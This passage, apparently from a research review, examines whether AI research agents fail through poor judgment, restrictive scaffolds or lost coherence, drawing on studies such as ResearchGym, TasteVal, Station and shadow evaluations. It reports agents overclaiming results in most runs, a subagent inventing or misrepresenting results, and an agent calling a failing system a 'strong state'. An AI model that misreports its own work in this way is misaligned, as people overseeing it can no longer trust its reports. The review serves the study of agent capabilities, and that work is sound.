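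| Task | Average of three runs, no hint | Best of three, no hint | One run with the hint | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without forgetting | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Matching images and text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Explaining time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | No valid result | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning from stored experience | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

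The hint raised the average from 0.39 to 0.53, but no run with a hint beat the baseline. In the reinforcement learning task, the agent's plan described the method correctly, but its program for generating extra training data never produced any. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution held the agent back more than ideas did. In the notation used earlier, the hinted runs are a small sample of R(H, A).

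People given a hint might struggle too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning papers from scratch, human researchers scored only 41% and the best agent scored 27% on the same papers. But the ordinary difficulty of research doesn't easily explain how the ResearchGym agent failed. When human ideas fail, they often leave performance almost unchanged. In the retest by Zhao and colleagues, 15 of the 19 changes moved accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction. The ResearchGym agent started with working baseline code that scored about 0.95 on average across the five tasks, and it ended at 0.39. Much of that loss came from methods it never got working properly.

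The figure of 1 in 15 reflects both bad ideas and bad execution, so it can't serve as a success rate for AI ideas. It is also old. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the study's other agents, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, are also several generations behind the current ones.

### Human and AI ideas carried out by people

The most direct way to avoid the base-rate problem is to have people carry out both human and AI ideas, as Si and colleagues did in the experiment described earlier. Their 43 projects tested 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas for new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as social bias, safety and mathematics. Participants chose a topic before they were randomly assigned an idea, then had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. Afterwards, 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

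Other experts had already rated the same ideas on paper. The table gives the average scores out of ten.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' final overall score, R(A, H), was 3.41, and the human ideas' score, R(H, H), was only 0.56 points higher. Much of the AI ideas' low score therefore reflects how poorly research ideas do in general. With each idea counted once, the difference between the two scores is not statistically significant (p = 0.175). It becomes significant if all 181 reviews are counted separately, but that overstates the evidence, because reviews of the same project are not independent.

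The study's main result is stronger. AI ideas lost 1.98 points between the two ratings and human ideas lost 0.63, and the difference of 1.35 is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). However, that difference combines the 0.79 points by which AI ideas led before execution with the 0.56 by which they trailed afterwards. More than half of it therefore measures how much reviewers overrated AI proposals on paper. Only the 0.56 bears on how much research suffers when an AI chooses the direction.

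The reviews explain some of the overrating. Experts who read only a proposal tended to assume that the method would work, and seldom looked for missing comparisons or high costs. AI proposals also included more work than could be done in a three-month project. In one, native speakers of several languages were to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The person who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer marked it down for that. People replaced a planned human evaluation like this for six AI ideas and no human ones, although excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

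Execution was similar for both kinds of idea. Reviewers gave the two sets of projects nearly equal marks for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. People spent an average of 113 hours on human ideas and 94 on AI ideas, which could have helped the human ideas, but those working on AI ideas said they knew their topic slightly better.

The result may not hold for current models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a review from September 2026, found no later results for this test. A repeat with current models would need far fewer than the 435 attempts per side calculated above, because average ratings carry more information than counts of successes and failures.

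### Whether agents can pick their own best ideas

Selection matters more when few ideas are good, because a researcher who can tell which ones they are avoids most of the work of testing the rest. The October 2026 study by Kanke can test this skill because agents ranked their proposals and predicted the results before AI executors ran every proposal.

Of the 415 proposed experiments, three AI auditors and two AI novelty judges rated 194 (47%) as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the source paper in a way that other researchers would be unlikely to think of. About three in five experiments from the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models, although all the models worked from the same papers and the same AI executors ran their experiments. A fixed base rate for the field can't explain a difference that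 large, so the quality of the chooser must matter too.

Kanke had no human researchers propose experiments, so we can't tell whether 47% is good. The auditors saw the results before they rated each experiment's value and tended to rank experiments higher if the prediction had come true, so some of the 194 may have got their rating by luck. To check the auditors, Kanke had a model plant a defect in a copy of each of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight of the defects and did not wrongly flag any of the originals.

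The ranking results depend less on a human comparison, because they concern whether an agent can tell its better ideas from its worse ones. The agents' top choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick from five. However, it was the favourite only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment the agent wrote down first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15), and in 47% of cases the two were the same experiment. The top choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

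The agents' predictions were better than their rankings. Kanke scored the predictions by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed its threshold, 0 if not), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the average pass rate from the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the source paper and the five plans, did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments.

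This is weak evidence that agents choose well among their own ideas, but it isn't strong evidence that they choose badly, because they knew every experiment would run and so had little reason to rank carefully. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their proposals and giving human researchers the same budget, which would supply the missing human baseline.

### Failures that the base rate does not excuse

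Most ideas fail, so researchers spend much of their time finding out that an idea has failed and deciding what to do next. Suppose one idea in ten works. A researcher who tries ideas one after another will on average meet nine failures before the first success. If each failure takes a day to recognise, the researcher spends nine days on failed ideas, and if each takes a week, nine weeks. Recognising failure quickly therefore matters more when fewer ideas work.

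A failed experiment can still be useful. At Spotify, only about 12% of experiments in the two largest testing divisions produce an improvement, but about 64% give a clear enough answer to guide a decision. Kanke's reviewers found that half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds were informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis. An agent that fails at a normal rate can still be a poor researcher if it ignores what its failures reveal.

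Garikaparthi and colleagues describe several such cases. In one run, Claude Code started a training job that crashed. The job's log stopped growing at 12:57 pm, but over the following hours Claude Code checked it at least six times, noted that the time was stuck, guessed that the computer was buffering the output, and kept waiting. In another run, the GPT-5 agent made the opposite mistake and cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were empty.

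Watching a training job is part of execution, but the same study found similar errors in judging ideas. In the reinforcement learning task, the agent wrote that its system was in a "strong state" although the system's average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. When results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or the length of training rather than the method.

The problem is common in newer models as well. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8. In the most frequent pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, the agent was aware of a fault but didn't correct it ("Uncorrected-SelfAware"). Agents overclaimed in 78.1% of runs. Human researchers also cling to failing ideas and overstate their results, and none of these studies measured how often, so the figures don't prove that agents are worse than people. But waiting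 hours for a crashed job is a mistake no matter how likely the underlying idea is to succeed.

Responding well to failure also requires tests that are likely to detect a working idea. The agent in the table-prediction run lacked such tests when it dropped six ideas in fourteen hours. Suppose each of six ideas has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 47%. If each test would detect a working idea only 20% of the time, six failed tests lower that chance only to about 40%. With an 80% detection rate, they would lower it to about 12%, and the agent would have had a much better reason to give up.

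## Whether scaffolds keep models from planning

In the shadow evaluations, the agent working on table predictions dropped six ideas in fourteen hours and never looked for a seventh. The model may have poor judgment, or the scaffold may have pushed it towards quick, small steps. The second explanation would be a case of under-elicitation, where a test shows less than a model can do because of its prompt, scaffold or budget. If scaffolds suppress planning but don't affect coding, tests will underestimate how well agents choose research directions while measuring their execution about right.

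### How a scaffold can discourage planning

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a script that selects 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000, most of them images with questions and answers. A fixed program uses the selection to train a model that answers questions about pictures, then scores the model on eight benchmarks. The agent then revises its script, and it has ten attempts in total. A model trained on a random selection scores 31.9 on average, and one trained on the whole pool scores 37.1.

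A greedy loop keeps a change only if it raises the score. One run by Claude Opus 4.7 went much like this, although its scaffold allowed other kinds of search. Its first selection balanced the sources of the examples and scored 33.06. Its second also favoured long answers and scored 32.88. The agent then stopped favouring long answers, although the 0.18-point drop was smaller than the standard deviation of scores among random selections (0.3). Its other eight attempts only changed how many examples came from each source, and the best of them scored 33.74.

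Tree search keeps several versions and can return to any of them, so it could have tried removing rambling answers from the long-answer version even while another version was ahead. With a separate exploration stage, the agent might instead use its first four attempts on unrelated approaches, such as balancing sources, favouring long answers, removing near-duplicates and picking the examples that are hardest for the model. It would then compare the scores and use its other six attempts on the best approach.

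Other features of a scaffold can discourage planning. An agent with a short context may lose the early results it needs to compare approaches. If no step requires the agent to propose alternatives, its easiest next move is usually to adjust the current version. If the scaffold requires a finished paper, as in the shadow evaluations, an agent whose search fails may write a paper about the failure. Letting the agent abstain would avoid this, though it might also make giving up easier.

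### Search strategies with the same model

If greedy loops were the main problem, replacing them should make agents much better. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing research scaffolds on 18 machine-learning tasks. In each task, the agent starts with a working method and has to improve it. All six scaffolds ran GPT-5.4 with the same code editor and a limit of 100 experiments, so they differed mainly in how they chose what to try next. The score is the improvement on hidden test data, as a share of the range between the worst and best possible results. The table also includes AdaptiveSearch, which Zou and colleagues built after seeing how the other six did.

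| Scaffold | Search strategy | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy at first, then several branches | 0.208 |
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy loop | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving population of programs | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Ideas listed in advance and tried separately | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Tree search | 0.132 |

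The greedy loop nearly tied with the best tree search and beat the other two, so greedy search does not hold agents back in general. But on single tasks, the choice of scaffold made a large difference. On one privacy task, GPT-5.4 scored 0.575 in the greedy loop and 0.011 in AIRA. On a task about learning from unlabelled images, it scored 0.003 in the greedy loop and 0.113 in AI Scientist v2. Anyone who tested the model on either task with only the lower-scoring scaffold would have concluded that it could hardly do the task.

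Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when small changes often help and stalls when most changes fail. They sorted the tasks by this property after the runs, and the greedy loop ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped and sixth on tasks where most changes failed. AdaptiveSearch applies this idea by switching to several branches once the score has stopped rising for a set number of steps. Its lead over the best tree search is only 0.015, which could be chance with 18 tasks. Like Papailiopoulos's branching method, it depends on having a score.

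### Optional advice and binding rules

Kang and colleagues tested more directly whether agents can plan when the scaffold requires it. They had Claude Opus 4.7 select training examples under five scaffolds, with ten attempts per session. One scaffold gave no guidance, one offered an optional list of possible strategies, and one offered optional summaries of methods from research papers. The fourth required the agent to write down an observation, the evidence for it and a hypothesis before each change. The fifth required it to write down a published method that it would adapt and why the method applied.

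| Scaffold | Attempts at a new kind of selection | Attempts based on concrete evidence | Average of sessions' best scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 27% | 57% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Optional list of strategies | 43% | 51% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Optional paper summaries | 38% | 70% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Required evidence and hypothesis | 34% | 91% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Required adaptation of a published method | 67% | 100% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

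With optional help, the agent mentioned more sophisticated strategies but still mostly adjusted quotas and length limits. When it had to adapt a published method, it tried a new kind of selection in two thirds of its attempts. In the best session, several adapted methods failed before the agent selected the examples on which the model made the largest errors. It then removed the most extreme of these, which were probably garbled. The result scored 34.9, higher than two published methods that used ten times as many examples (34.5 and 34.1).

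Only 20% of attempts under this rule improved the score, compared with 30% without guidance. The rule produced fewer small gains but led to a better approach, as expected if rewarding every small gain discourages exploration.

The effect on behaviour is clearer than the effect on results. The average rose by only 0.3 points, and scores under the rule varied by more than that between sessions. Requiring evidence and a hypothesis lowered the average, so more careful planning did not always help. The paper rule also combined several changes, including structured notes and a library of methods, so some of the benefit may have come from the supply of good ideas.

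The exploration rule in the shadow evaluations was closer to optional advice. After trial runs with too little exploration, Kirgis and colleagues barred the agents from starting to write their papers for 48 hours, but let a subagent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. Both agents still settled on a direction within hours. They could also have started again by launching subagents with no record of the failed approaches in their context, but they rarely did, although they routinely used subagents for other work. Papailiopoulos, by contrast, used a scaffold that imposed fresh starts, and scores rose. The shadow evaluations therefore show that Opus 4.8 explored little when it could avoid exploring, but not how well it would have done if it had been forced to explore.

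### Attempts to repair the shadow evaluations' scaffold

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve coauthors whether a stronger scaffold could have fixed the problem if an agent failed to reach even a moderate standard. Eight said maybe, three said yes and one said no.

To check, the team repeated the table-prediction task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. If the agent stopped with budget left, a loop restarted it with a new review of its draft. This agent found and used a dataset with a real shift, whereas the Opus 4.8 runs had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But it also ran underpowered tests and produced nothing new, so a fault specific to OpenClaw, the scaffold in the main runs, is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the Codex version received nearly all of the same instructions, so a fault in those would have affected both. The team also spent less time tuning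 the Codex version.

The team had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold, using logs from the trial runs and the software's documentation. Fable 5 put too much weight on a single run, made sweeping changes, and swapped rules in and out without addressing the main problems. Improving a scaffold from a few failed runs is a research problem, and Fable 5 made some of the same mistakes as the agents had. But Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so an unrestricted model might have done better.

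### Separate coders, longer thinking and teams

In TasteVal, the model that chooses the experiments never sees the code, which could lead to worse choices. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Opus 4.8 both choose the experiments and write the code. Its compute multiplier was 0.84 with a separate coder and 0.80 alone, a ratio of 1.05 (95% CI 0.69 to 1.67). Working alone, it ran about three times as many training runs, scored its work about half as often and was slightly more likely to follow up on random changes in the score. Using a separate coder does not seem to have hidden much of the model's ability, but the confidence interval allows for a substantial effect in either direction.

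Longer thinking had a larger apparent effect. Jaffe and Sherburn changed the scaffold so that Opus 5.0 had to keep working during an experiment until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On six tasks, they estimated that this made the model 1.38 times as efficient (95% CI 0.86 to 2.18), and it raised the total cost by 53%. The interval includes 1, so there may have been no benefit. If the estimate is right, the gain equals about six weeks of improvement on TasteVal at the recent rate for new models.

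The extra thinking also changed how Opus 5.0 worked. It often predicted numerical results before seeing them, listed conditions for cancelling an experiment and searched the literature more widely. Its usual scaffold had allowed all of this but did not require it. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they made only limited efforts to get the best out of their models, so other changes might help more.

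Kanke tested whether a team would propose better experiments than a single agent. In each team, two copies of a model read the paper and drafted experiments separately, a third criticised the drafts, and a fourth kept, revised or merged them into five proposals. Teams therefore had to compare alternatives, which a greedy loop does not do. On average, teams produced 0.71 more proposals per set of five that reviewers rated sound, valuable and new, but the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Each set cost $23.90 for teams and $15.30 for single agents.

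The two smaller models seemed to benefit most from working in a team. GPT-6 Luna went from 0.71 good proposals to 2.00, and Muse Spark 1.3 from 0.14 to 1.00. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly worse in a team (3.14 compared with 3.33), but its final answer was too long for six of the seven papers, and Kanke had to request it again with less reasoning. Such a technical limit can make a team look worse than it is. The team's final decision-maker also had no tools and could not check the literature itself.

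### Minimal guidance and a research community

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested how far agents get with little scaffolding. Its system, ResearchArena, gives an agent a computer science topic and short guidelines for finding an idea, planning experiments and writing a paper. Kimi Code (running K2.5), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Codex (GPT-5.4) produced 117 papers in total, at about $9 per paper. An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.06 for papers from FARS, an elaborate automated system that cost about $1,040 per paper.

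This suggests that elaborate scaffolding adds little, but the AI reviewer judged paper quality poorly. Its scores for accepted and rejected papers from a leading conference differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the scores of all three agents fell. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

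ResearchArena had a planning stage, but in 18% to 33% of papers, depending on the agent, the experiments differed from the plan or from what the paper described, for example by leaving out a promised comparison. Experiments were too limited in 26% of Claude Code's papers, 41% of Codex's and 82% of Kimi Code's. All three agents worked from the same guidelines, so ResearchArena's scaffold can't explain this spread, although each agent also used its own coding software. More computing power did not help Codex, whose average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when it repeated eight of the topics on more powerful GPUs.

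At the other extreme, a scaffold can organise a community of agents. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) adapts Station, an environment in which six agents choose their own projects, run experiments and read one another's papers. A supervising agent makes each of the others keep to the direction it chose for a minimum period. Every 50 rounds, in a step called Meta Reflection, each agent reconsiders whether its work would interest human researchers.

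Du and Chung gave Station the research questions of three conference papers and withheld the findings, which they had divided into 10 to 12 parts per paper. Station recovered 62.7% of the parts on average. Codex's multi-agent system recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist v2 recovered 14.4% to 20.6% depending on its model, although both had as much time for experiments as Station. This is the best evidence of under-elicitation among the scaffold comparisons on open-ended questions, because AI Scientist v2 ran the same models as Station.

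Planning rules explain only part of the difference. On one task about whether a game-playing program forms internal plans, Station recovered 75.8% of the findings. Without the supervisor and the reflections it recovered 57.9%, still far more than the other systems' 6.1% to 19.2%. The rest of its advantage may come from mixing models, the shared archive or other features that the experiment did not separate. The supervisor's rule might have helped the agent that gave up on table predictions, but it could have kept the personas agent even longer on the first method it tried.

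There are three reasons to trust the scores less. The game-playing paper dates from 2025, so the models may have read it in training, though AI Scientist v2 would have had the same advantage. Chung also coauthored that paper, and his knowledge of the answer could have influenced the design. Like other tests that compare agents with a human paper, this one gives no credit for different but equally good findings.

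Du and Chung tried to correct for this by asking an author of the game-playing paper to rate 24 proposals that did not overlap with its findings. The author gave 75% of them 1 or 2 points out of 5, because those proposals focused on details that would reveal little about the main question. Station got its agents to pursue a subject further, but many of the questions they chose still did not seem worth asking, at least in the judgment of one researcher who had already chosen different questions.

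### Whether a better scaffold can be ruled out

No finite number of failed scaffolds can rule out a better one, so someone who believes in under-elicitation can always reply that one may exist. But failures can make that less likely. Suppose there is an even chance that some practical scaffold would bring agents' choices up to human level, and that each serious attempt would find one 30% of the time if it existed. Five independent failures would lower the chance from 50% to about 14%. If each attempt would find one only 5% of the time, the same failures would lower it to about 44%.

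For open-ended research, the attempts so far are closer to the 5% case. Kirgis and colleagues tried two scaffolds with similar instructions on only two questions, so their results are weak evidence that no scaffold would help. Station's results suggest that some scaffolds do help.

A failed scaffold is informative only if it changed what the agent did. If agents avoid an exploration rule, the result can't show whether exploration would have helped. If they do explore, test their ideas properly and still end up with poor directions, something other than a lack of planning held them back. In a small example from the study by Kang and colleagues, an agent required to give hypotheses backed up far more of its decisions with evidence but got a lower score.

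A stronger test would repeat the shadow evaluations with an exploration stage that no subagent can waive, a minimum size for experiments, a required fresh start after repeated rejections, and an option to report that nothing was worth publishing. People who expect a better scaffold to work could tune it on practice questions, then freeze it before seeing the real ones. Human researchers could direct the same agent under the same rules. If the agents followed the rules and still chose clearly worse directions than the human researchers did, that would be strong evidence against under-elicitation for those models.

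Under-elicitation can explain the gap only if better scaffolds improve projects directed by AI, R(A, H), more than projects executed by AI, R(H, A). A new scaffold might improve execution just as much or more, and the gap would then stay the same or grow. None of these scaffold comparisons measured both kinds of project.

### Models that plan only when made to

The evidence suggests that models can plan to some extent but often don't unless they have to. A model that could not plan would produce poor alternatives even if its scaffold required them, but Opus 4.7 tried new approaches more than twice as often under a binding rule, and one of them produced the best result in the experiment. Opus 5.0 began writing down predictions and stopping conditions when it had to keep thinking.

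A lab could easily correct this tendency by writing one general rule and using it on every project. The agent would still choose the direction. But if the rule named promising methods for a particular question, a person would have made part of the choice, and a good result would be weaker evidence about the agent's own judgment.

A rule for when to plan is harder to write. In *FML-bench*, the greedy loop came first on tasks where small changes often helped, so an agent that always explored would waste experiments on them. AdaptiveSearch explored when its score stalled, while Station held reflections on a fixed schedule. On an open question, a researcher has to recognize without a score or timer that an approach is no longer worth pursuing. The agents in the shadow evaluations did not do this, even though their own reviewing subagents never accepted a draft.

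## Whether agents lose coherence rather than choose badly

An agent that keeps polishing a rejected paper may have misjudged the paper's chances, or it may have lost track of what the project was for. Coherence is the ability to keep track of a goal, instructions and earlier results over a long run. Researchers often test how agents choose directions in projects that last days, but test execution in tasks that last hours, so lost coherence could easily be mistaken for poor research taste.

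An agent might make the right move 90% of the time in its first hour and 50% of the time by its sixth day, both when writing code and when deciding what to try next. It would score about 90% on an hour-long coding test and, if the decline was steady, about 70% on its decisions over a six-day project. It would look 20 points worse at choosing than at coding, although it was equally good at both at every point.

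A lab would need to know whether its agent loses coherence or has poor judgment. Better memory would help an agent that loses coherence, both on long projects that a human directs and on those it directs itself, but an agent with poor judgment would still choose badly even with a perfect memory.

### How agents lose context

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A research agent fills this window with commands, code and the output of its experiments. When the window is nearly full, many scaffolds compact it by having the model write a summary and continue from that instead of the full record.

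In the arithmetic project described earlier, the first summary might record that extra sums raised the score by one point on a test of 1,000 sums. After another compaction, the summary might keep only the claim that extra sums help. The agent would then build on a result that could be due to chance, and nothing in its context would give it reason to doubt the result.

Agents can lose instructions in the same way, following fewer of the original ones as a run goes on, which is called instruction drift. In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues saw agents make wrong tool calls and invent facts as their runs progressed. The summaries tended to lose important details, while irrelevant tool output often took up much of the context window. People working on a long project usually skim such output and remember only what matters.

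### How errors compound

Small errors can also ruin a long project even when the agent forgets nothing. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent and a single error is fatal, an agent will finish a 10-step project about 90% of the time, a 100-step project about 37% of the time, and a 500-step project less than 1% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave a similar explanation for agents' limits, noting that they often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

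Real agents do better than this calculation when they catch their mistakes. An agent that corrects nine errors in ten has an effective failure rate of 0.1% per step and will finish 100 steps about 90% of the time. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had been told to check its subagents' work, caught all five.

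Agents can also do worse than the calculation predicts, because errors are not always independent. If a false result gets into a summary, it can mislead the agent at every later step.

Error correction probably helps agents more with execution than with choosing directions. A crashed program produces an error message, and an agent can check a reported number against the log, but a poor choice of direction often produces no warning. Suppose an agent is 99% reliable at both, corrects nine in ten of its execution errors and corrects none of its bad choices. It would then have about a 90% chance of getting through either ten choices or 100 execution steps without an uncorrected error. Letting the agent choose directions would still reduce its chance of success, but because of missing feedback rather than weaker judgment.

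### Signs of lost coherence in the shadow evaluations

The agents in the shadow evaluations acknowledged several rules early on and later broke them. Both final papers exceeded the length limits for the paper and the abstract. Each agent also had a paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest AI reviewing tool available to it, but only one used it. Kirgis and colleagues blame this partly on compaction.

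Forgetting is a weaker explanation for the unspent money. The personas agent used just over a third of its $3,000 model budget and the table-prediction agent about 41%, but both could check their spending and remaining time at any moment and, according to the logs, often did. They knew their budgets and planned badly around them, which is closer to poor judgment than to lost context. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have a poor sense of how much an agent can do in an hour because they learned from text about people. They point to a similar problem on PostTrainBench, a test of training small language models, where the organisers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, overspent when it repeated the table-prediction task.

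A software fault provided a rough test of how much lost context mattered. OpenClaw sometimes mishandled the digital signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning, which crashed the session. The repaired scaffold then started a new session and gave the agent a short note about the error and a pointer to its project files, but the agent lost some of its accumulated context. This happened 14 times in the table-prediction run (about once every 10 hours) and five times in the personas run (about once every 29 hours).

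Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference between the two runs in paper quality or the kinds of failure. If lost context were the main problem, the run with 14 resets should have gone much worse. The table-prediction paper did score one point lower overall, but the runs had different questions and reviewers, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate effect. A reset can also help by clearing away an old assumption. Papailiopoulos's agents improved when they kept their files but restarted with an empty conversation.

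Two other features of these runs suggest that lost coherence isn't the whole explanation. The agents continued to do the engineering well during the same six days in which their research went wrong, so a difference in test length doesn't explain the contrast. Engineering may still need less coherence, because an agent can often fix a crash from the latest error message alone, while a decision to change course depends on everything it has tried. GPT-5.6 Sol also reread its instructions on every turn and still ran underpowered experiments. It can't have forgotten the instructions, although it may have lost track of earlier results.

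The reviewing subagents provide evidence on both sides. One spotted the flaw that later sank the table-prediction paper, so the model could recognise it when it had a clean context. But the main agent had received that criticism and still made a poor decision.

### Failures of coherence and failures of judgment

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro developed hypotheses, planned the experiments and evaluated the output, while Claude Code wrote and ran the code. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a conference for AI-written research, along with 47 of the 253 other valid submissions.

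The table sorts the failures from this study and from ResearchGym by their most likely cause.

| Likely cause | ResearchGym | Trehan and Chopra |
|---|---|---|
| Lost coherence | Context limits; losing track of parallel experiments | Lost memory and context |
| Poor judgment | Overconfidence in weak hypotheses; tuning settings when the approach needs to change; settling on the first approach that runs | Declaring success too soon; weak scientific taste; too little knowledge of the field |
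| Either or both | Experiments that can't be compared; poor use of time and computing | Drifting from the planned method; falling back on habits from training |

The coding agent lost coherence in Trehan and Chopra's projects. It made up new settings for its experiments instead of looking them up in the plan, and it called functions it had written earlier with the wrong inputs. When it wrote a paper, it relied on recent files and forgot the original idea, so the paper read like a list of experiments with no motivation. Session logs helped, but the growing number of files became hard to manage.

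ResearchGym's agents had particular trouble running several experiments at once. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave one version of their agent a tool for starting jobs in parallel and checking on them later, which should have let it test more ideas. Its average score was 0.13, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary version. In one run, the agent saw an error message but kept checking the job for another 22 messages until the same error reappeared.

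**Poor judgment.** Some failures happened during planning, before the agents had run any experiments, so the length of the project can't explain them. In one of Trehan and Chopra's projects, on world models, the agents recommended an experiment that could not finish within the limit of six hours on one GPU. The plan for another project assumed a fixed set of training data, although its method has to collect data as it learns.

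Agents in ResearchGym also had similar ideas in separate runs, though they began each run with no memory of the others. On the task of matching images and text, every method was meant to make the model's predictions more confident. On the materials-science task, all three methods kept chemical terms from being split. Lost context can't explain why agents with fresh contexts favoured the same approach, but it might explain why they didn't abandon it later.

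An agent that changes five settings at once may not understand controlled experiments, or it may have forgotten the previous settings. It is just as hard to tell why an agent drifts from its planned method. In the first world-models project, the coding agent hit time limits after 1% of the training steps. It then replaced the planned method with a simpler one, which removed the idea the project was meant to test. The agent justified the change as more efficient, so it may have misjudged what mattered rather than forgotten the plan.

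Trehan and Chopra listed drift among the main problems in all three failed projects, but listed memory problems only for the successful one. That project got further than the others, so it had more opportunity for memory problems, but the agents evidently overcame them. Trehan and Chopra did not count how often each problem occurred, and their four attempts used models from 2025.

ResearchGym's results over time are also ambiguous. Agents' scores usually stopped rising after about nine of their 12 hours. Giving them another 12 hours and $10 did not help, as they spent much of the extra time on retries. Garikaparthi and colleagues think cluttered context may be responsible, but scores would also level off if the agents had run out of ideas. The one run that beat the published method had a strong first hypothesis and kept careful track of its results.

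### Long tasks with checkable answers

METR's time horizons are the best evidence that agents can now stay coherent through long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths, and the model's horizon is the length at which the curve puts its chance of success at 50%.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest in March 2025 was about an hour. METR's earlier set of tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, but the new set includes much longer tasks.

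The exact figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human completion times. The growth rate of the time horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

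Even 62 hours is short compared with the months researchers spent on the papers in the shadow evaluations. If the chance of failure per hour of human work were constant, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 160-hour project, about a month of full-time work, only 1.6% of the time (0.5^(160/27)). It could therefore fail at open-ended research even if its judgment were as good as a person's. But this calculation also predicts failures in engineering, which the agents in the shadow evaluations completed.

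A time horizon also measures how long a task takes humans, not how long the agent ran. An agent might finish a 27-hour task in two hours, and METR's result would then show that it could carry out a lot of work, but not that it could remember its instructions for days.

Agents may also be less coherent in ordinary work than METR's tasks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's figures for agents doing the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The difference need not come from lost coherence, because real tasks may have vaguer instructions and depend on unwritten knowledge. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret OpenAI's lower results.

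Checkable tasks can't settle whether loss of coherence is the problem in open-ended research, because their feedback helps agents recover it. An agent that has forgotten half its plan can run the scoring program and see how far it is from the goal, while an agent with an open question has to remember what would count as an answer. Jaffe and Sherburn's models became about half as efficient without a score, but that experiment could not show whether they lost track of the goal or made worse choices because they lacked the information.

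### Short tasks that require judgment

Most models still show weaknesses on tests of single proposals, such as *TASTE*, SnyderBench and *IdeaTaste*, which don't involve a long project. METR's staff also found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, although designing an evaluation doesn't require remembering days of experiments. Lost coherence therefore can't be the only reason that agents score poorly on research judgment.

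But these tests leave out the decisions that looked worst in the shadow evaluations, the ones made after the first experiments failed. A model could be mediocre at picking questions because its judgment is weak, and bad at changing course because it has lost context.

Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer to testing whether models learn from results. Researchers at Epoch AI had leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, play a complex board game repeatedly and gave them a place to write down lessons. The models still did not improve, even after 30 games. They may have written poor notes or failed to use good ones.

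### A test at decision points

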